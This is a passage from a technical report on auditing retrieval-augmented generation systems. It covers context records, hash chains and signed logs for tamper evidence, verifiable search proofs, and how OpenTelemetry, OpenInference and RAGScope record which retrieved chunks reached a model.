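To rely on a rerun, an auditor therefore needs an index snapshot, the user's permissions at the time and the exact query, including any query the model wrote. The embedding model, the reranker and the code that assembles the prompt have to be the original versions. The search has to give the same output for the same input, and the hardware may have to match. If the question came in the middle of a conversation, the auditor also needs the earlier turns.

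A rerun shows what the stored system produces today. To confirm that the same text reached the model in, say, March, an auditor needs some trace of the original prompt to compare with the rerun. A hash is enough. Suzuki's pipeline stores one for every stage, so a match confirms the prompt even if nobody kept its text. A mismatch shows that something differed but not what the model received.

Suzuki considers a stored output weaker than a reproducible one, because it cannot show that the approved system still behaves the same way. That is a fair point about change control, but the stored text is more direct evidence of what a model received on a particular day. It also lasts longer. European rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation on medical devices for at least ten years, and Suzuki notes that a processor model may not be available for that long.

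### In the document but not in the input

Researchers can measure the gap between what is available and what a model receives when they know which passage holds the answer. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) used 500 questions whose source paragraphs were all in a collection of 20,958. A list of those paragraphs would have shown the evidence as available for every question. But cutting the paragraphs into 80-token chunks and discarding very short ones already destroyed the answers to 23 questions, while 140-token chunks destroyed the answers to only 3.

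When the system retrieved five chunks, it found the right paragraph for 83.4% of questions on average, and the assembled context contained the answer for 79.6%. The model's answer matched the expected one exactly for only 36.7%. With three chunks, the context contained the answer less often (74.9%), but the model was right more often (48.1%). Muthyam suspects that longer contexts distracted the small model or exceeded its input limit. If they exceeded the limit, even the assembled context would include text the model could not use.

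The benchmark of financing documents by Alam, described earlier, has a similar gap. His audit checks whether each supporting quotation appears in both the source document and the window the models received. It flags 36 of the 470 items, and a check of the source documents alone would have caught only 5 of them. No retriever chose these windows, so the rate doesn't measure how often a search system loses evidence.

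Alam also asked whether missing evidence makes answers unstable. Twelve model configurations answered every item 20 times, and he counted an item as unstable for a configuration if the 20 answers were not all the same. The rate was 8.7% for items that passed the audit and 33.8% for the 17 items whose evidence was truly absent. Before testing a repair, he wrote down a prediction that instability would fall below 16.1%. The repair gave 10 items a new window of the same length that contained the quotation. Their instability fell from 26.7% to 20.8%, a change small enough to be chance. Although the test was small, he was right to withdraw the claim that missing evidence caused the instability, because the flagged items were also harder and mostly involved numbers. A reviewer who finds the evidence missing from a context record has good reason to distrust the answer, but cannot assume that supplying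 the evidence would have fixed it.

A list of identifiers is evidence about text only if somebody can still use each identifier to find the text. The first version of Alam's audit software looked up each source by the item's identifier, although the files were stored under different names. As a result, it never opened the source for 150 of the 470 items, and it reported no error. The corrected version lists the 49 items it could not check in a separate category.

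### What an availability record can establish

Availability provenance is much better for ruling out what a model read than for confirming it. If the current travel policy was not in the collection on the day of the question, the search could not have returned it, and the remedy is to add it. A context record contains only the five chunks that went in, so a reviewer who notices that the policy is missing cannot tell whether nobody had indexed it, the employee lacked permission, or other chunks outranked it. But the exclusion is only as reliable as the availability record's coverage, because text can also arrive through an unfiltered link, a web search or something the user pasted in.

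Access rights concern what a user could retrieve. Suppose a mistake lets the contractor, who should have access to only 400 chunks, search 12,000 for a week. Context records would show only the restricted chunks that reached the model in response to the contractor's questions. The company needs the availability record to judge how serious the mistake was, because only that record shows everything that was exposed. If the company must also notify the people whose information the assistant processed, it needs the context records too.

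An availability record can reveal the cause of a failure without showing what the model received. *ContextNest* describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that approves a supplier under a risk threshold the organisation replaced long ago. The old policy is still in the index beside the new one. A dated list of versions would show both, and the organisation could remove the old one without learning which version the agent had used for this supplier.

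This does not justify conclusions about individual answers. *ContextNest* also tested 30 questions on which archived and current documents contradicted each other. BM25 retrieval led to 28 acceptable answers with the archived versions in the index and 27 without them. At least one of the failures came from an archived document, which gave an outdated format for error messages. But a list showing the archived versions as available would have given readers the same reason to doubt all 30 answers.

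The table sets out which records a reviewer needs for the questions that come up most often.

| Audit question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Was the current policy in the collection that day? | Availability provenance |
| Which documents could this user's questions have exposed? | Availability provenance, including permissions and the filtering rule |
| Did the search miss a relevant chunk that was there? | Availability provenance and the retriever log |
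| Did the search find a chunk that the application then dropped? | Retriever log and context record |
| Did the model receive the current policy, and in what wording? | Context record |
| Did the model receive text that this user was not allowed to read? | Context record and the permissions at the time |
| Does the answer misstate the text the model received? | Context record and the answer |
| Would the stored system still assemble the same prompt? | Index snapshot, query, permissions and software versions, plus the original prompt or its hash |
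| Did a particular passage change the answer? | Context record, plus experiments with the passage removed or altered |

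## What a context record contains and how it is protected

A context record should let someone who was not involved in a model call establish which retrieved text the model received and where that text came from. Part of this is easy. *ragR* (2026) describes an R package that logs the user's question, the final prompt, the identifiers and text of the retrieved chunks, the names of the chat and embedding models, and a timestamp. If the staff assistant kept such a log, it would contain the sentence about 150 euros. But the listed fields do not include a document version, so a reader might not be able to tell that the sentence came from a superseded policy.

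### Fields and the questions they answer

Field names vary between logging tools (OpenTelemetry, a common standard, has its own), but the fields below cover most of what an auditor is likely to ask about.

| Field | Audit question |
|---|---|
| Request and call identifiers | Which question, and which model call, does this text belong to? |
| Time | Which policies and permissions were in force? |
| Search query, as sent | What did the system look for? |
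| Document identifier and version | Was this the current policy or an older one? |
| Chunk identifier | Which entry in the index supplied the text? |
| Character offsets | Which part of the document did the model receive? |
| Content hash | Is the text on file today the text the model received? |
| Position in the prompt | Which of two conflicting passages came first? |
| Changes to the text | Did software cut, summarise or rewrite the passage? |
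| Index snapshot | What else could the search have returned? |
| Embedding model | Which model produced the vectors behind the ranking? |
| Prompt template | Which instructions surrounded the passages? |
| Language model and route | Which model wrote the answer, and through which service? |

The call identifier matters because a model that summarises a long conversation may receive the whole travel policy, while the model that answers the employee receives only the summary. If a log identifies both calls only by their request, a reader could wrongly conclude that the answering model had the full policy.

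A version number is reliable only if nobody edits a document without changing the number, which is one reason to add a hash. Offsets can also be unreliable, because a PDF file has no fixed sequence of characters until software extracts its text. Some programs also count characters while others count bytes, and the euro sign is one character but three bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding. "Characters 3,200 to 4,800" may therefore select a slightly different passage after a software upgrade. Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI*, recommend recording how software divided a text as well as the location of each passage.

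Offsets are also useful when chunks overlap. *MOF-VERIFY* (2026), which describes a system for checking hypotheses about porous crystalline materials, cuts 1,252 documents into 34,957 chunks of 512 tokens, with 64 tokens shared between neighbours. A sentence in the overlap belongs to two chunks with different identifiers and hashes. An auditor who finds one chunk missing from the context has to check whether the other supplied the sentence.

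*MOF-VERIFY* also shows why the query belongs in the record. For 144 of its 276 test items, the archived search queries are worded differently from the later official version of the item. Reconstructing the queries from the official wording would have produced a different search for those items. The researchers disclosed the differences in wording and kept the results. They also gave the exact revision of their embedding model, a detail that Darapaneni and colleagues want in every such record.

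A context record needs more than the language model's name and version. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times each to the same version of one Claude model with the same settings. The output varied for 31 prompts through Anthropic's own interface and for 2 through Amazon's service.

The record should include the answer, or at least point to a stored copy, because repeating the request may not reproduce it. Suzuki repeated identical requests to 14 commercial deployments, and in 12 of them the conclusion of at least one assessment changed. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, treats re-running a hosted model a month later as a new experiment. Even on an operator's own hardware, exact repetition depends on details such as which other requests the server processed in the same batch. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists many such details and warns that recording all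 of them still would not guarantee identical output. An auditor who wants to know what the model received does not need most of these details.

### Recording at the model call

The application should write the record from the finished request, as it sends it to the model. Anything it logs earlier may still change.

A full transcript cannot replace a context record, because it may include tool results that software had cleared from the context or shortened before the model was called. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) and *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) both describe agents that keep a complete log but reduce what is in the context window. To work out from the log what the model received at step 40, for example, an auditor would have to apply the reduction rules to the conversation as it stood at that step.

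A transcript can also lack text that the model did receive. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, study whether coding agents use the stored notes that memory systems supply to them. Some of the software adds notes to the outgoing request without saving them in its own history, so the researchers record requests at the interface to the model. They also log where each note should appear in the request, then check that location in the recorded request. They classify a note as fully exposed, clipped (the model received only the beginning) or unknown. If exposure is unknown, they do not give the stored note to the model that judges its use. Likewise, if the recorded request does not show that a chunk arrived whole, the operator should not use the index to fill in the chunk's text in the context record.

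Even "the finished request" has to be defined carefully, because developers usually pass their settings to a software library that builds the message. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) describes a failed batch of 100 calls in a test of whether language models acting as judges give the same verdict when they receive the same request again. A setting meant to turn off the model's extended reasoning was missing from the message the library built. Every response ran into the length limit, and none was usable. The archived hash didn't reveal the omission because it covered the settings passed to the library, not the message sent to the model.

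The researchers' logging scheme calls for two hashes of each request. Software computes the first after sorting the fields alphabetically, so two requests with the same content have the same hash. It computes the second from the fields in the order it sent them. The second hash is needed because the first cannot reveal a defect in field order, and such a defect had already forced the researchers to discard 160 calibration items.

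The model's server makes the last conversion by combining the messages into a single sequence of tokens, using its own template. An operator who runs the model can log that sequence, but a customer of a hosted model can log only what it sent and whatever the provider reports about later edits.

### The travel-policy answer as a record

A record of the call that produced the 150-euro answer might look like this. The names are invented, the hashes are shortened, and only one of the five passages is shown.

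```
request          7041
call             7041-1
time             2026-10-14 09:32:07 UTC
query            hotel limit per night
index snapshot   staff-rules-2026-10-13
embedding model  embedder-A, revision 4
prompt template  staff-answers, version 12
language model   model-B, August 2026, provider's own interface
request hash     c41e...
answer hash      07bd...
```

passage          2 of 5
  document       travel-policy, version 2024
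  chunk          7
  characters     3200-4800
  changes        none
  text hash      9f2c...
  text           "... up to 150 euros a night ..."
```

An auditor can look up the 2024 version in the company's document store and find that it had lapsed by October, so the record does not need a field for this. A label such as "current" could also be wrong. If the record is complete, the other four passages would show that the current policy was absent.

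Auditors who deal with many systems may prefer a common vocabulary. PROV, which W3C, the World Wide Web Consortium, has endorsed as a Recommendation, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a document. Dublin Core describes an activity as something that takes place over time and acts on or with entities, and an agent as something that bears responsibility. In a shortened form of PROV's notation, the record becomes:

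```
entity(policy2024)
entity(passage2)
entity(prompt)
entity(answer)
activity(assembly)
activity(modelCall)

wasDerivedFrom(passage2, policy2024)
used(assembly, passage2)
wasGeneratedBy(prompt, assembly)
wasDerivedFrom(prompt, passage2)
used(modelCall, prompt)
wasGeneratedBy(answer, modelCall)
```

In words, the passage came from the 2024 policy, the assembly step used it to build the prompt, and the model call used the prompt to produce the answer. The notation also works well for rewritten text. If software had summarised the passage, the summary would be a separate entity with a wasDerivedFrom link to the original.

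The list deliberately omits wasDerivedFrom(answer, passage2). W3C defines derivation as transforming or updating an entity, or constructing a new one from an existing one. The prompt meets this definition because it contains the passage, but the answer meets it only if the passage influenced the model, which a log cannot establish.

PROV also allows imprecise records. A developer could write used(modelCall, staffRulesIndex), and a reader would take it to mean that the model had received the whole index. PROV has no direct way to express that the two travel policies contradict each other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance for agents, proposes adding "support" and "contradict" as relations, because they depend on comparing a source's content with a claim.

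### Storing the text or a reference to it

The sample record contains the passage itself, but an operator could keep only the reference and the hash. English text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so five chunks of 400 tokens come to about 8 kilobytes. The table excludes the question, the instructions and the answer.

| What the operator stores | Per call | Per million calls |
|---|---|---|
| Text of five chunks | 8 kB | 8 GB |
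| Five references of 100 bytes each | 0.5 kB | 0.5 GB |
| Five references, plus one copy of every chunk in the index | 0.5 kB | 0.5 GB, plus 0.064 GB once |

A hundred bytes is tight but workable. The common SHA-256 hash takes up 64 bytes when written in hexadecimal, which leaves 36 for the identifier, version and offsets.

References are sixteen times smaller, but they work only while the text can still be found. If the company re-cuts its documents into 300-token chunks in November, "chunk 7" will refer to different text or to nothing. The hash would reveal the mismatch but could not restore the old wording. The wording would also be lost if the company deleted the 2024 policy, even just to tidy up.

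Zhu and Zhang could not recover the exact settings of nineteen early runs because those runs pointed to configuration files stored outside their own folders, and the files later changed. They therefore treat any conclusion from those runs as exploratory. Their main evidence comes from runs that had sealed the configuration inside the run's folder.

The method in the third row of the table avoids most of the trade-off. The operator copies each distinct chunk once into an archive separate from the search index, files it under its hash, and stores only the hash in each record. For the invented company's 40,000 chunks, the archive takes up 64 megabytes, and it grows only when the text changes. If the company must delete a passage, it can remove the archived copy instead of searching every record. But summaries and other text written for a single call are unlikely to be identical, so the operator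 has to keep each one in full.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that files each model response under a hash of the entire request, so that it can replay a run without calling the model again. A hash of the whole request suits replay, but it would not avoid storing the same chunk repeatedly, because two employees who receive the same five chunks for differently worded questions generate different hashes.

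This kind of storage matters more for agents than for single questions. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports 8,076 model calls for 150 programming tasks, with an average input of 31,600 tokens. At four bytes per token, that is about 126 kilobytes per call, or 126 gigabytes per million calls. Most of it is repetition, because the software resends the earlier conversation at every step. Storing every request whole would take nearly 7 megabytes per task. If the input grew steadily, it would reach about 63,000 tokens by the end of a task, so storing each piece once would take about 250 kilobytes, plus a short list of references for each call.

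### A system that checks its references

Islam and Thain built a system that keeps both a fixed text and precise references to it (*The Other Half of Workflow Portability*, 2026). Scientists who move a computation from one supercomputing centre to another need to know the new centre's limits and rules. The system collects these in a "site profile", partly by having a language model extract them from the centre's documentation.

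The system saves each web page with its address, the time it fetched the page, and a hash. It cuts the pages into chunks along their headings and gives every sentence and table row an identifier. The model receives these labelled sentences and must return each proposed fact with the identifiers of the sentences that support it. Ordinary code checks that each cited sentence exists, concerns the right centre and came from a chunk the system retrieved for that fact. The model gets one chance to correct a rejected fact before the system discards it.

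For example, the profile of the Stampede3 system in Texas lists four graphics processors per node in one group of machines. The evidence entry for that figure contains the page address, the heading, the chunk identifier and the table row. The scheduling software had reported no value, and the profile records that discrepancy. References this specific would let the company in the travel example check whether the model had received the sentence "This policy lapses on 31 March", not just some part of the policy.

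The researchers built 108 profiles for three centres, and all 5,592 citations the system accepted passed the mechanical checks. But about 1% to 4% of the values in the profiles were wrong, depending on the centre. Some of the wrong values may have come from measurements rather than documents, but a citation can also quote a real sentence from the right page that doesn't support the value.

Omissions were a larger problem. At Notre Dame, the profiles contained only 77% of the values they should have had. One missing item was the storage space the centre provides to research groups, although the documentation describes it, so the software rejected a job the centre could have run. The citation checks could not catch such omissions because they apply only to facts the model proposes.

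Unlike many companies' systems, this one searches a frozen set of pages by keyword, so the same query returns the same chunks. A company whose rules change every week would have to keep the old sentences and their identifiers after each update.

### Making changes to the log detectable

Someone at the company might want to alter the record of the 150-euro answer after the employee complains. A hash lets an auditor detect the change if the auditor got the original hash from a source the company could not alter. A matching hash shows that the entry has not changed since the software computed the original, but not that the entry was true at that moment or that the log is complete.

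A hash chain links the entries. If e₁, e₂ and so on are the entries and H is the hash function, each link is:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The prototype by Ojewale and colleagues starts its hash chain from a fixed value, stores the previous and current hash with each entry, and includes a program that recomputes the chain and reports the first mismatch. If someone edits entry 500 of 1,000, its hash no longer matches the stored one. But a person who can write to the whole file could recompute that hash and all later ones in moments, and someone who deletes the last ten entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. An auditor can detect either change only with an independent copy of a later hash. With that copy, the auditor can prove that nobody has changed, removed or reordered any entry up to the one with that hash.

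*VCT* (2026), which applies this idea to conversations with language models, traces it to an older design by Schneier and Kelsey that also changes the secret key as the log grows. An intruder who takes over the machine can then falsify new entries but cannot alter earlier ones undetected. Conversations can branch, so the *VCT* system commits to a final hash for each branch.

A simple chain can also break when several programs write at once, since two of them may attach entries to the same predecessor. Zhu and Zhang had a related accident when two copies of their software wrote to one folder. A test meant to contain 100 requests received 285, and 21 items had conflicting results. They voided the whole day's data but kept it on file. *AUDITA* (2026) reports that a draft Internet Engineering Task Force standard for hash-chained agent records assumes a single writer.

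A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without reading the others. Software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. With a million records, the company could use 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to prove that the employee's record is under the root without disclosing anyone else's questions. The proof would not show whether the company had left other records out of the tree.

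A digital signature proves that someone with a particular private key approved a particular sequence of bytes. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that signs each request a language model makes to an outside tool. The software first converts the request to a standard form, so that a difference in spacing or field order does not invalidate the signature. The security analysis excludes insiders and fully compromised systems. That exclusion is serious in a dispute with the operator, because an operator who writes a false record can also sign it.

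*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes the same objection to CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service. Its hashes reveal tampering, but customers have to trust Amazon, which is no help if their dispute is with Amazon. The remedy is to keep hashes outside the operator's control. A timestamping authority can sign a hash together with the time, which proves that the record existed by then, and a public log or blockchain can hold a Merkle root. If the text is predictable, outsiders may learn something from a published hash. For example, if a record contains "The limit is 120 euros a night", someone who guesses the wording can hash the sentence with every amount up to 1,000 and look for a match. Adding a secret random value to the text before hashing prevents this.

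Zhu and Zhang combine several of these measures. Their software writes to the log before and after every attempt to reach a model. When a run ends, it records every file's hash in a manifest and makes the folder unchangeable, and a separate tool later recomputes the hashes. The paper prints the hashes of the resulting archives so readers can detect later changes. The raw responses remain restricted, but their hashes are included in the public files.

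A separate counter also helps detect missing log entries by reserving a number before each attempt. It reached 52,988 for the two main campaigns, while the log accounts for 52,574 responses and 413 transmission failures. One attempt has neither, probably because something interrupted it between the reservation and the result. An operator of a retrieval system could similarly compare the number of context records with the number of calls on the model provider's bill.

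A second party's log would be stronger evidence than the operator's own counter. *AUDITA* describes PeerReview, an older design for distributed systems in which each participant signs all its messages and records them in a tamper-evident log that others audit. PeerReview can trace a detected fault to the responsible participant, and honest participants can refute false accusations. If model providers signed a receipt for the hash of each request, the company in the travel example could prove what it had sent, and could not later substitute another version.

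### Proving that a search was correct

Many companies rent their search service and may want evidence that the provider ran the search it promised. Ansari found that none of four large vendors offered cryptographic provenance for the collections they search. Researchers have built prototypes that could provide part of that provenance.

In *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the provider publishes a commitment to each snapshot of its index. The commitment is a short value that fixes the snapshot's contents without revealing them. The provider then answers queries normally. If a client disputes a result, the provider generates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without exposing its private inputs. The provider could not produce a valid proof if it had changed the result by using an outdated snapshot, cutting the search short or favouring certain documents.

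*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) does the same for HNSW, the graph-based search that many systems use. This is difficult because each step of the search depends on the distances found in the previous one, and no short certificate exists for the final result. The proof therefore has to cover the whole route, including every point the search visited and every comparison it made. *Atlas* rearranges the algorithm into a fixed number of uniform steps and moves the work that depends on the size of the index into a preparation stage. For an index of a million vectors, a proof takes 0.8 seconds to generate and 40 milliseconds to check. For 100 million vectors, generating it takes 2.0 seconds.

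A proof occupies 16.5 kilobytes, about twice the size of the five chunks in the travel example. Proving a million searches one after another would take more than nine days at that speed, so generating proofs only for disputed results, as *V3DB* does, seems sensible for most purposes. But *V3DB* groups vectors into clusters and compresses them, and Avramov and colleagues found that this method misses too many of the nearest vectors for practical use. They were comparing it with their own system, but the weakness of clustering is plausible because a search cannot find a close vector in a cluster it has not selected.

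Both systems prove that the result follows from the committed index, but not that the index was complete or well constructed. Qiu and colleagues also leave it to others to decide which snapshot is current and to verify the conversion of the question into a vector, and their system cannot force a provider to produce a proof. If the staff assistant's provider used either system, the proof would confirm that the search had correctly returned its 50 chunks, including both travel policies. Avramov and colleagues suggest combining such proofs with proofs of the model's own computation, so that a client could verify an answer from beginning to end. The combined proof would also have to cover the software that assembles the prompt, because that software left out the current travel policy.

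## How developers' tracing tools record retrieval

To debug a RAG system, many developers install a tracing tool instead of designing their own log. A trace logs one request through a system, and each span within it covers one step, such as a search or a model call. Different tools can read the same trace only if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines such names for applications built on language models, as part of a community standard that also covers web requests and databases.

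### A search and a model call in OpenTelemetry

Suppose the company in the travel example had turned on every optional field. The trace of the hotel question would include these two spans, shortened and with invented values:

```
retrieval span
  gen_ai.data_source.id         staff-rules
  gen_ai.retrieval.query.text   hotel limit per night
  gen_ai.retrieval.documents    id travel-2024-7, score 0.91
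                                id travel-2026-3, score 0.84
                                ... 48 more

model-call span
  gen_ai.request.model          model-B
  gen_ai.usage.input_tokens     2300
  gen_ai.input.messages         "Answer from these passages. ...
                                up to 150 euros a night ..."
```

The retrieval span describes the search results. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, each document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, but the text is not required. The data source field names the collection without giving its version or the user's permissions, so the span contains little information about what the model could have retrieved.

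The field `gen_ai.input.messages` comes closest to recording what the model was given to read, because tools must list the messages in the order the application sent them. But tools may let users filter or shorten the messages, so a passage that is missing from the log may still have reached the model. Some applications put retrieved passages in the system instructions. Tools record these instructions in a separate field if the provider accepts them separately from the messages, so an auditor has to check both fields.

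OpenTelemetry's guidance is that tools should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user asks for them, because they are often sensitive and large. Recording the search query and the list of documents is optional too. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* explains that many tools capture content only if the developer sets the variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` to true. The trace normally still includes the number of input tokens. If a search returns 50 chunks of 400 tokens each and the input was 2,300 tokens, an investigator can tell that the model received at most five whole chunks, but not which ones.

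Developers who want the text can store it on the span, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends external storage for production systems that handle sensitive data or a lot of data, since it allows separate access controls. The specification doesn't yet define a common format for these references and has only a to-do note for it. The code that uploads the text may also alter it first, for example to remove names, and any copy on the span should then contain the altered version. This may be right for privacy, but the copy is then no longer an exact record of what the model received.

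Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save space. Under the specification, the upload code should run whether or not the system keeps the trace. If the company stored text only on spans, it might have no record of the request that an employee later disputes.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. According to Greptime, version 1.37 replaced the separate log event for each message with a single list of messages, and version 1.40 added the retrieval span. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they still had "Development" status and that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Tools built for version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep producing the old format unless the user opts into the new one. A trace may therefore lack a retrieval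 span even though the system ran a search.

### OpenInference

OpenInference is another set of conventions, maintained by Arize, a company that sells tracing software. Arize's *OpenInference Semantic Conventions* describes OpenInference as stable and says the two standards are expected to converge. OpenInference covers retrieval in more detail than the other standard.

| What a developer can log | OpenTelemetry | OpenInference |
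|---|---|---|
| Search results | At least identifiers and scores | Identifiers, scores, text and metadata |
| Reranker's input and output | No dedicated fields | A list for each |
| Retrieved text inserted into the template | No dedicated field | Can be a template variable |
| Messages sent to the model | Yes | Yes |
| Identifiers of the chunks inside a message | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

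For the hotel question, the reranking span would list the 50 chunks the reranker received and the eight it kept, but not which five remained after the later cut to fit the token budget.

The template variables are better evidence. In OpenInference's example, a variable called `context` contains the retrieved text. In the company's system, this variable would contain the five chunks, separate from the question and the instructions. But they would be in a single piece of text without document identifiers, unless the application had added labels. OpenInference also has a general kind of span for the code that passes context from a retriever to a model. A developer could use one to log what went into and came out of the token budget step, but would have to choose to do so.

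Since May 2026, Arize's tracing tool Phoenix has converted OpenTelemetry fields to OpenInference when it receives them (Arize, *OTel GenAI Semantic Convention Auto-Conversion*, 2026). This helps when an application uses one standard and the viewer expects the other, but it can't restore text that the application never captured.

### No field connects a chunk to a prompt

Siddharth Pandey develops RAGScope, an open-source tool that scores retrieval pipelines before release. Pandey writes in *How RAGScope Knows Which Chunks Your LLM Actually Used* that no OpenTelemetry attribute records whether a chunk was in the context window. This matches OpenTelemetry's official attribute list, *Gen AI*, which has a field for retrieved documents and a field for messages, but none that links an entry in one to a passage in the other. The list marks all its current fields as moved to a new repository, which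 already has operations for memory and planning that the list lacks, so a linking field could appear there first.

In *Retrieval Convention for RAG in OpenTelemetry Spec*, WalidZein asked whether OpenTelemetry had a convention covering the query, the lookup, the scoring and "context selection or filtering". The retrieval span has fields for the query, the source and the scores, but none for selection.

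Pandey's statement needs one qualification for agents. If a model searches by calling a tool, the same call identifier can appear on the tool's span and next to the result in the messages. An auditor can then match a whole set of search results to its place in the model's input, but cannot use the identifier to tell apart the chunks within the set or to detect that the provider cleared the result after the request arrived.

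In an ordinary pipeline, the application pastes the retrieved chunks into a message, usually without their identifiers. A sample span in Arize's documentation contains a single string with several postal rules, followed by an instruction to answer from the documents above. A person can see roughly where each rule ends, but software can trace the rules back to the search results only by matching their wording.

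### Matching by text

RAGScope uses the wording. The code that Pandey publishes works as follows:

1. Collect the prompt from every model-call span in the trace.
2. Take the retrieved chunks in order of rank, and look for the full text of each one, character for character, in any of those prompts.
3. Mark the chunks found as "in context" and number them. The numbers follow the search ranking, not the order in the prompt.
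4. Divide the number of marked chunks by the number retrieved.

As a formula:

score = 100 · |{c in R : text(c) occurs in some prompt}| / |R|

In Pandey's example, the retriever returned ten chunks and three of them appear in the prompt, so the score is 30. The only change the application needs is to log the text. The method should work well in the common case where a framework such as LangChain or LlamaIndex pastes chunks into a template unchanged. In other cases, the score can be much too high or much too low.

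| What happened | Result of the match |
|---|---|
| The trace lists no retrieved documents | Score of 100 |
| The trace lists identifiers but not the chunks' text | Score of 0 |
| The trace contains no prompt | Score of 0 if it lists any chunks |
| The application changed a line break within a chunk | Chunk missing, though the model received it |
| The token budget cut off the end of a chunk | Chunk missing, though the model received most of it |
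| A summary replaced the chunk | Chunk missing, though some of its content arrived |
| Two chunks have the same text and the application inserted one | Both marked as in context |
| A chunk went only to a model that reranks or summarises | Marked as in context, though the answering model never received it |

The top row scores 100 because of a rule that treats a trace without chunks as a question that needed no search. OpenTelemetry's default settings also omit the documents, so the company's hotel question could score 100. If a developer then turned on the list of documents with identifiers only, the score would drop to 0, even though the pipeline had not changed.

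Pandey warns about missing text and, in reply to a reader, acknowledges that matching fails when text is paraphrased or reformatted. Logging can also reformat text. OpenTelemetry lets tools store the messages as a JSON string, in which a line break becomes a backslash followed by the letter n. A tool that searches this string without decoding it will miss every chunk that contains a line break.

Duplicate text can make it unclear which document the model received. The old and current travel policies might contain the same paragraph on how to book. If the application inserted the old policy's copy, the match would also mark the current policy's copy, and a reader could wrongly infer that the model received the current policy.

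The last row of the table could produce the largest error. If the staff assistant gave all 50 chunks to a language model for reranking and logged this as an ordinary model call, every chunk would match and the score would be 100. The correct score is 10, because only five of the 50 chunks reached the model that wrote the answer. Searching only that model's prompt would fix this.

Even when correct, a low score is normal in a system that retrieves many chunks and then selects a few. When the score is below 60, RAGScope recommends retrieving fewer chunks, which for the hotel question would mean five instead of 50. But the reranker would then have only the five nearest chunks to choose from, and a useful chunk in twentieth place would never reach it.

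The application has the identifiers when it assembles the prompt, so it could write them to a custom field on the model-call span, alongside the text. Some tools already show the stages separately. For example, ragobserve, a small open-source package, displays the results before and after reranking and, in another view, what the application sent to the model.

### Scores computed on the wrong set

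Developers often use traces to calculate quality scores, and the most common ones depend on which set of passages goes into them. Precision is the share of the passages that are relevant. Recall is the share of all relevant passages in the collection that the set contains. Faithfulness is the share of the answer's claims that the passages support. (RAGScope also calls its own score "precision", although it measures how many chunks arrived and not whether they were relevant.)

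Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant about parental leave. Four chunks in the collection are relevant. The retriever returns ten chunks, with the relevant ones at ranks 1, 3, 7 and 9, and only the top five fit within the token budget. The answer makes four claims, each supported by a different relevant chunk.

| Score | Computed on R (ten chunks) | Computed on C (five chunks) |
|---|---|---|
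| Precision | 4/10 = 40% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Recall | 4/4 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Faithfulness | 4/4 = 100% | 2/4 = 50% |

A team that tracked only precision would not notice that half the evidence was gone. If answers about parental leave were poor, a team that calculated recall on R would see that the search had found everything and would probably blame the model, even though the budget was the cause.

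The faithfulness score of 100% is misleading for a different reason. The model did not receive the chunks that support two of its claims, so it must have based those claims on something else, perhaps general knowledge of what companies usually offer. The claims happened to match this company's rules, but if the company adopted an unusual rule, the model could make the same guesses and be wrong. Developers could not have detected that risk from the earlier score.

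Judging a model's answer against the search results (R) can also make the model look worse than it is. Suppose a summarising step changes "apply eight weeks ahead" to "apply eight days ahead", and the model repeats the error. The model would appear to have invented the deadline, but it was faithful to the text it received, and the developers should fix the summariser.

How much of what a search returns reaches the model's context varies a lot between real systems. Little was lost in Muthyam's experiment, but in experiments by Derehag and colleagues, the token budget removed most of the evidence when results were not reranked.

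Scores on R are still the right ones for tuning a retriever. A Langfuse guide (2025) tests the retrieval step alone with different chunk sizes, using a language model to judge whether the returned chunks are relevant. But the chunk size that scores best on retrieval may not be the best for the whole system. If the sizes are in tokens and the retriever always returns ten chunks, a 2,000-token budget has room for all ten chunks of 128 tokens but only three of 512.

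### The collection behind the scores

Recall also depends on A, because its denominator is the number of relevant chunks in the whole collection. If someone adds a fifth chunk about parental leave and the retriever returns the same ten as before, recall on R falls from 100% to 80%. A developer who compares the two scores needs to know that the collection changed.

Shin (2026), in *The Corpus-Provenance Gap in RAG Evaluation*, reviewed seven evaluation and tracing tools: Braintrust, LangSmith, Langfuse, W&B Weave, Arize Phoenix, Promptfoo and Maxim. Several of them keep versions of prompts, model settings and test questions, and LangSmith shows which documents the system retrieved for each query. Shin found none that could report which documents were in the collection when an evaluation ran. Separate tools such as lakeFS can keep versions of the data, but Shin found no documented standard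 way to attach a version to an evaluation. This is one practitioner's review as of February 2026, and the products may have changed since.

Shin's main concern is that developers generate test questions from documents already in the collection. Every such question has an answer there, so the test never measures what the system does when the answer is missing. Among the teams Shin had worked with, the overlap was often 100%. One remedy is to remove some of the source documents, perhaps 20%, and check whether the system responds to questions about the removed documents by stating that it has no answer.

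Shin proposes hashing each document when it enters the collection and keeping a list of file paths, hashes and upload times. A combined hash of the list, stored with each evaluation, would show whether two runs used the same documents, and the list would show which ones differed.

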